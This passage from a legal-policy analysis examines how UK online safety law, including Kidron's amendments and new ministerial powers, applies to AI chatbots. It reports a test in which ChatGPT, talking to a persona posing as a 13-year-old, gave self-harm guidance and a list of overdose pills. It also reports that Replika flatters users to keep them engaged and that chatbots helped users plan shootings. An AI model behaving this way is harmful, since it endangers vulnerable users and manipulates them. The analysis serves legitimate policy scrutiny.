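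Winston Taylor raises the same problem and concludes that the Act does not expressly deal with it, but this overlooks section 192(7). Normally, a provider must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. If a bot generated the content, the provider applies this test to "a person who may be assumed to control the bot" or, if known, the person who actually controls it.

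Judging intent by the person assumed to control a bot works well when someone has programmed the bot to post terrorist slogans, because whoever wrote the slogans presumably meant them. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because that person would probably be someone at the company, who may have been trying to stop it from producing such content. Without the necessary intention there is no offence, so there is no illegal content and no duty to act on it. Winston Taylor likewise finds it more convincing to infer intent behind a bot that follows fixed rules than behind a less predictable one.

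The problem is smaller for some kinds of content. Under section 59, content can be illegal because possessing or viewing it is an offence, so an indecent image of a child can be illegal whatever the intentions behind the tool that made it. For content harmful to children, the test is its effect on children, and section 192's rules about states of mind do not apply. The answer the Leeds teenager received could therefore be harmful content even if nobody meant to harm her, provided that it falls into one of the regulated categories.

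Woods analyses sections 59 and 192 in *Ofcom's Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*, her response for the Network to Ofcom's draft guidance. She argues that Ofcom concentrates too much on individual posts. In her view, the duties are about how a provider designs and runs its systems, so the provider should consider kinds of content before any particular item exists. She says it does not have to examine the state of mind of each person who shares something, and that the standard of proof should be the civil one, the balance of probabilities.

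That approach would suit chatbots better than Ofcom's. A provider could ask whether its model tends to produce text of a kind associated with terrorism offences, without having to find an intention behind each reply. But one of Woods's main examples is an intimate image that people repost without consent, which remains linked to an original offence. When a chatbot composes new praise for Islamic State, there is no earlier offender. Her paper does not discuss section 192(7) or whether a chatbot's answer is user-generated, search or provider content. It mentions chatbots once, as a tool platforms could use to discourage people from posting racist messages.

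## Competing proposals for extending the Act

Under the Act, whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is regulated may depend on whether the chatbot searched the web, and hardly anyone defends this. The proposals for changing the Act differ mainly over whether it should cover harm that isn't illegal and who should write the new rules.

### Design and risk

Viscount Colville of Culross told the House of Lords in late 2025 that the Network had set up a ChatGPT-5 account posing as a 13-year-old. He said that within two minutes the chatbot was discussing mental health, eating disorders and how to cut yourself safely, and that within 40 minutes it had produced a list of pills for an overdose. Parallel Parliament reproduces his speech.

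The tester used one persona on one account. Colville did not say what the tester typed, how hard they had to push for the list, or whether the account gave ChatGPT the user's age. The test shows that the chatbot could give such answers to someone presenting as a child, but not how often real 13-year-olds get them or whether later versions still give them.

The test alone does not prove a gap in the Act either, because Colville did not say where the list came from. OpenAI probably owed a search duty over the list if ChatGPT found it online, but no safety duty if ChatGPT wrote it unaided.

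The test is better evidence that a chatbot can do harm without anyone committing a crime. Encouraging suicide can be an offence, but only if somebody intends it, and OpenAI presumably intended the opposite. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), the law firm Stephenson Harwood gives material that encourages self-harm as an example of chatbot content that is dangerous but not illegal. A law limited to illegal output would probably not have covered any of the conversation.

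Colville's other example was Replika, an app that gives each user a personal companion. He said that 2% of children aged 9 to 17 had used it, and that it was designed to affirm users and keep them engaged. Months of flattery could harm a child even if no single message fell into one of the Act's categories of harmful content.

Woods proposes making companies responsible for choices like these. She told the Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026 that companies control the "choice architecture" of their services, so it is fair to expect them by law to address it. For a chatbot, that would presumably mean assessing how readily it agrees with distressed users and how much it prolongs conversations, then changing the product. The idea developed from the duty of care that Carnegie UK published.

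The difficulty is telling a company in advance what it must do. Smith points out that, under Schedule 4 to the Act, the measures in Ofcom's codes must be detailed enough for providers to understand what they involve in practice. Age checks can be described in that detail, but measures against emotional dependence are much harder to specify, because a chatbot with a human persona might isolate one teenager and help another practise French. Woods would leave more to judgement. But she has also complained that Ofcom concentrates on what the Act spells out, so a general duty about chatbot design might achieve little until somebody wrote the details.

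### Baroness Kidron's amendments

Colville was speaking for Baroness Kidron's amendments 479 and 480 to the Crime and Policing Bill. Kidron is a crossbench peer who founded the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation. When Colville pressed Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, about Replika, Hanson said he would consider the comments. Hanson also objected that the peers' approach did not fit the Act's enforcement regime, in which Ofcom relies mainly on civil penalties.

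Kidron returned in March 2026 with a set of criminal offences, which the Lords passed on 18 March. Parallel Parliament gives the text of one of them, amendment 422D, on terrorism and national security. It defined an AI chatbot as a generative AI system designed to respond to users in a way that mimics a human. Under it, a person would commit an offence by:

- creating, supplying or making available a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism or real-world violence, threatening national security or encouraging activity that threatens public safety;
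- making a chatbot available without assessing the risk of its producing such content;
- identifying that risk and failing to take steps to reduce it before release.

The maximum sentence was five years in prison.

None of this depends on whether a chatbot connects users or searches websites, so the classification problem disappears. The offences also make somebody legally responsible for what the chatbot generates, filling a gap that Hall identified. Kidron told peers that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, which leaves no perpetrator to pursue, and that Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints. She cited a report by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help users planning shootings in the US.

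The first offence was drafted so broadly that, read literally, it did not require the supplier to have intended the content or been careless about it. A company that had taken every reasonable precaution might still commit it if a user tricked the chatbot into praising a bombing. A volunteer who put a chatbot online for free could face the same charge. Kidron accepted that the amendments needed work and offered to perfect them with both sides of the House over the following weeks.

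It is unclear whether the Network backed the offences. Kidron said that 45 expert organisations supported her amendments, but did not name them. MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026) reports a joint statement by 31 organisations and individuals in favour of her proposal, but its summary does not name the signatories. The Network may well have signed, since the statement argues, as the Network often does, that the government was overlooking systemic harms beyond illegal content. But the Network's having supplied a test of ChatGPT to support the 2025 amendments does not show that it endorsed prison sentences, and Woods has generally argued for duties that a regulator enforces.

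### A power to rewrite the Act

The government wanted to keep chatbots within the Act and write the rules later. In February 2026, after the Grok episode, it promised to make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's illegal content duties. The Prime Minister, Sir Keir Starmer, said in a government press release that technology was moving fast and the law had to keep up.

On 2 March the government published a new clause for the Crime and Policing Bill, later debated as amendment 429B, which became section 216A of the Act. It lets the Secretary of State amend any provision of the Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power. Parliament can accept or reject the regulations but cannot amend them.

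The power covers any internet service capable of generating AI content. Ministers could therefore put duties on a one-to-one companion app without anyone having to decide whether its output is user-generated, search or provider content.

In *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026), Woods criticised both the scale and the limits of the power. She said the change was "basically" introducing a third of the Online Safety Act, and that ministers could add as many unforeseen rules as they wanted. She thought it normal to amend one Act through another, but not to give ministers such wide powers to do it. She also objected that any rule about chatbots had to relate to illegal activity, because it had to fit a Bill about crime, whereas the problems with chatbots include mental health and addiction. "So you end up with a partial solution," she said. These criticisms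 are compatible because ministers can change almost anything in the Act, but only for a narrow set of purposes.

Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, made a similar point about scrutiny in *Round 2*, the day after the clause appeared. He asked what would happen if Parliament agreed with only some of the regulations, and whether it would have any independent information about their effects. Ofcom could provide some, but he doubted it would, because it sees its job as implementing rules, not arguing for better ones. He also thought the power was wide enough, in principle, to let ministers create new criminal offences, and suggested ruling that out. But he did not say such powers are necessarily wrong when technology changes this fast.

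Others Yan interviewed saw arguments on both sides. Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer at Brunel University, noted that ministers could already add offences to the Act by regulations, but called the remaining parliamentary supervision "extremely limited" and worried that such broad powers might impede accountability. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, said nobody should grant such powers lightly, but these were tied to specific harms and so were not necessarily unlimited.

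Kidron objected that the amendment's wording was broader than what ministers intended to deliver. Officials had told her that they had drafted the scope as widely as possible but meant to narrow it in the regulations, and that they could not guarantee the final rules would cover generative AI or search. She also said that the amendment did nothing about enforcement, and that Ofcom had so far imposed one fine under the Act, of £55,000. That figure was out of date, since Ofcom had already imposed a much larger fine, but this does not affect her point about the amendment.

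In April the government offered, as a compromise, to report by the end of the year on what it had done. Kidron said she had been met with "process, not action", and asked the Lords to insist on her amendments. Hanson replied that both sides wanted to protect children and disagreed only about what would be effective and enforceable. He argued that the government's route kept "a coherent approach under the Online Safety Act", according to Parallel Parliament.

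Coherence matters to a company that already answers to Ofcom for its search function, because under Kidron's scheme the police might investigate the same conversation using a different definition of a chatbot. But the government was willing to create criminal liability for some AI products, and the same Bill made it an offence to make or supply "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. The Bill became law at the end of April as the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Stephenson Harwood's account of the Act describes section 216A and the nudification offences, but none of Kidron's offences.

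### Restricting children's access

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which became law at about the same time, added section 214A to the Online Safety Act. Ministers can use it to make specified internet services prevent or restrict access by children under a given age to the whole service or to particular features, including through time limits and curfews. The restrictions need not concern illegal content, so for children this power avoids the limit that Woods had criticised in the other Bill.

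The government consulted on how to use it and received more than 116,000 responses. In June it announced that under-18s would lose access to chatbots that primarily offer sexualised content, and that other chatbots would have to withhold sexual role-play from children. Pinsent Masons' *UK social media restrictions for under-18s confirmed* describes the first measure as a minimum age of 18 for chatbots that act as a "romantic companion" or have similar intimate functions.

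In July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) added a requirement for chatbots to give all under-18s regular breaks. DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) gives the risk of excessive use and emotional attachment as the reason. Of the 16- to 21-year-olds who responded to the consultation, 59% wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations, although respondents may not be typical. Chatbots typically used for business or customer service will be exempt.

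A compulsory break is a rule about design, so it is closer to Woods's concerns than a duty about illegal content is. But it does not restrict what the chatbot says before the break, so a companion app could give the Leeds teenager instructions for self-harm in that time and still comply with the rule.

DSIT also promised stronger action on harmful mental health advice, and has not ruled out banning children from some services. For now it points to the medicines regulator, the MHRA, which can act against chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. A general-purpose chatbot that gives advice without making such a claim may fall outside the MHRA's remit.

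DSIT describes the remaining gap too narrowly. It says the Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most, and requires them to deal with both illegal content and content harmful to children. This overlooks Rei-Anderson's argument that the provider of a regulated chatbot may owe no safety duty over what the chatbot writes. Requiring every chatbot to deal with illegal content would not cover harmful but legal answers from chatbots outside the Act, or those that regulated chatbots write without running a search.

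Section 214A also does not protect a vulnerable 19-year-old. Hall saw some merit in regulating more strictly for children, but thought it could become a way to avoid the harder question of how far freedom of expression protects what adults see online. He warned that an age restriction works only if the service complies, or if Ofcom notices the breach and is willing to act.

### Doubts about extending the Act

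Rei-Anderson worries that extending the Act could lead to over-enforcement. His example is Hugging Face, a site where people download AI models. If it had to assess every model it hosts for the risk of illegal output, the task could be far larger than ordinary content moderation. Much would depend on the drafting, since a site that only stores model files does not generate anything.

Rei-Anderson is also concerned about privacy. A provider might decide that it can only prevent illegal answers by monitoring individual conversations, in which people confide things they would never post. Some providers already do this to some extent. Rei-Anderson mentions an account that OpenAI suspended after its automated monitoring flagged it. The company reportedly did not tell the Canadian authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. A legal duty could still make such monitoring more widespread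 and intrusive. He would prefer a "deeper rethink" to a quick extension, and notes that data protection law offers another route. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was reportedly investigating X and xAI over the Grok deepfakes.

Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects that chatbots would need their own set of rules, because the existing ones are designed for social media and search. He argues in the firm's *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’* that this would further complicate an already very complex Act that people still criticise as inadequate. He would rather the law set objectives and let platforms work out how to meet them. His objection applies more to the government's approach than to Woods's, although he also wants thorough research and consultation before any new law.

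Smith, who doubts that amendments can repair the Act, warned in November 2026 of a cycle in which Parliament swings between flexibility and detailed rules. He explicitly did not address the plans to bring AI services into scope, but the chatbot proposals seem to fit his description, moving from an open-ended power in April to a rule about compulsory breaks by July. The Network is more optimistic that the Act can be repaired and has published a ten-point plan to strengthen it.

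### The law in December 2026

Ministers have apparently not yet used section 216A. In July DSIT was still promising to close the loophole "swiftly", and on 9 November Smith described the extension to AI services as planned, with the powers already in place. Woodhouse's October briefing for the House of Commons Library still described the Act as applying to user-to-user and search services.

| Measure | Probable legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
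|---|---|---|
| All chatbots must act on illegal content | Section 216A | Promised in February and July; apparently no regulations yet |
| No sexualised chatbots or sexual role-play for under-18s | Section 214A | Announced in June; detailed definitions still to come |
| Compulsory breaks for under-18s | Section 214A | Announced in July; length and frequency undecided |
| Action on harmful mental health advice | Undecided | Options under consideration, including bans |

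The first regulations on children's access will cover the ban on social media for under-16s, not chatbots. The *Fact sheet* (2026) from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) says that the government will lay them before Parliament by the end of the year and that the changes should take effect in spring 2027. DSIT said in July that further regulations would follow within a year, so the chatbot rules could arrive as late as summer 2027.

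Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State at DCMS, announced a further law on 8 September, this time an Act of Parliament. According to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), it would make major technology companies build protections for children into devices. The announcement followed talks with Apple and Google about blocking nude images, which had produced commitments she considered inadequate. She also said apps used by children would have to stop them accessing or sharing nudity. This might affect chatbots that generate pictures, although her statement did not mention chatbots. If the Bill is broad enough, peers could use it to propose the wider duties that would not fit in a Bill about crime.

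Woods would rather build on the present regime than replace it. The Lords committee opened its 3 November session with her by citing Ofcom's finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the children's duties took effect. She replied that enforcement was only beginning, and that an entirely new regime would cause delay and discourage companies from complying with the current one. That is a good reason to keep the rules for social media, but it has less force for standalone chatbots that the Act does not cover, because their providers have no duties under it to comply with.
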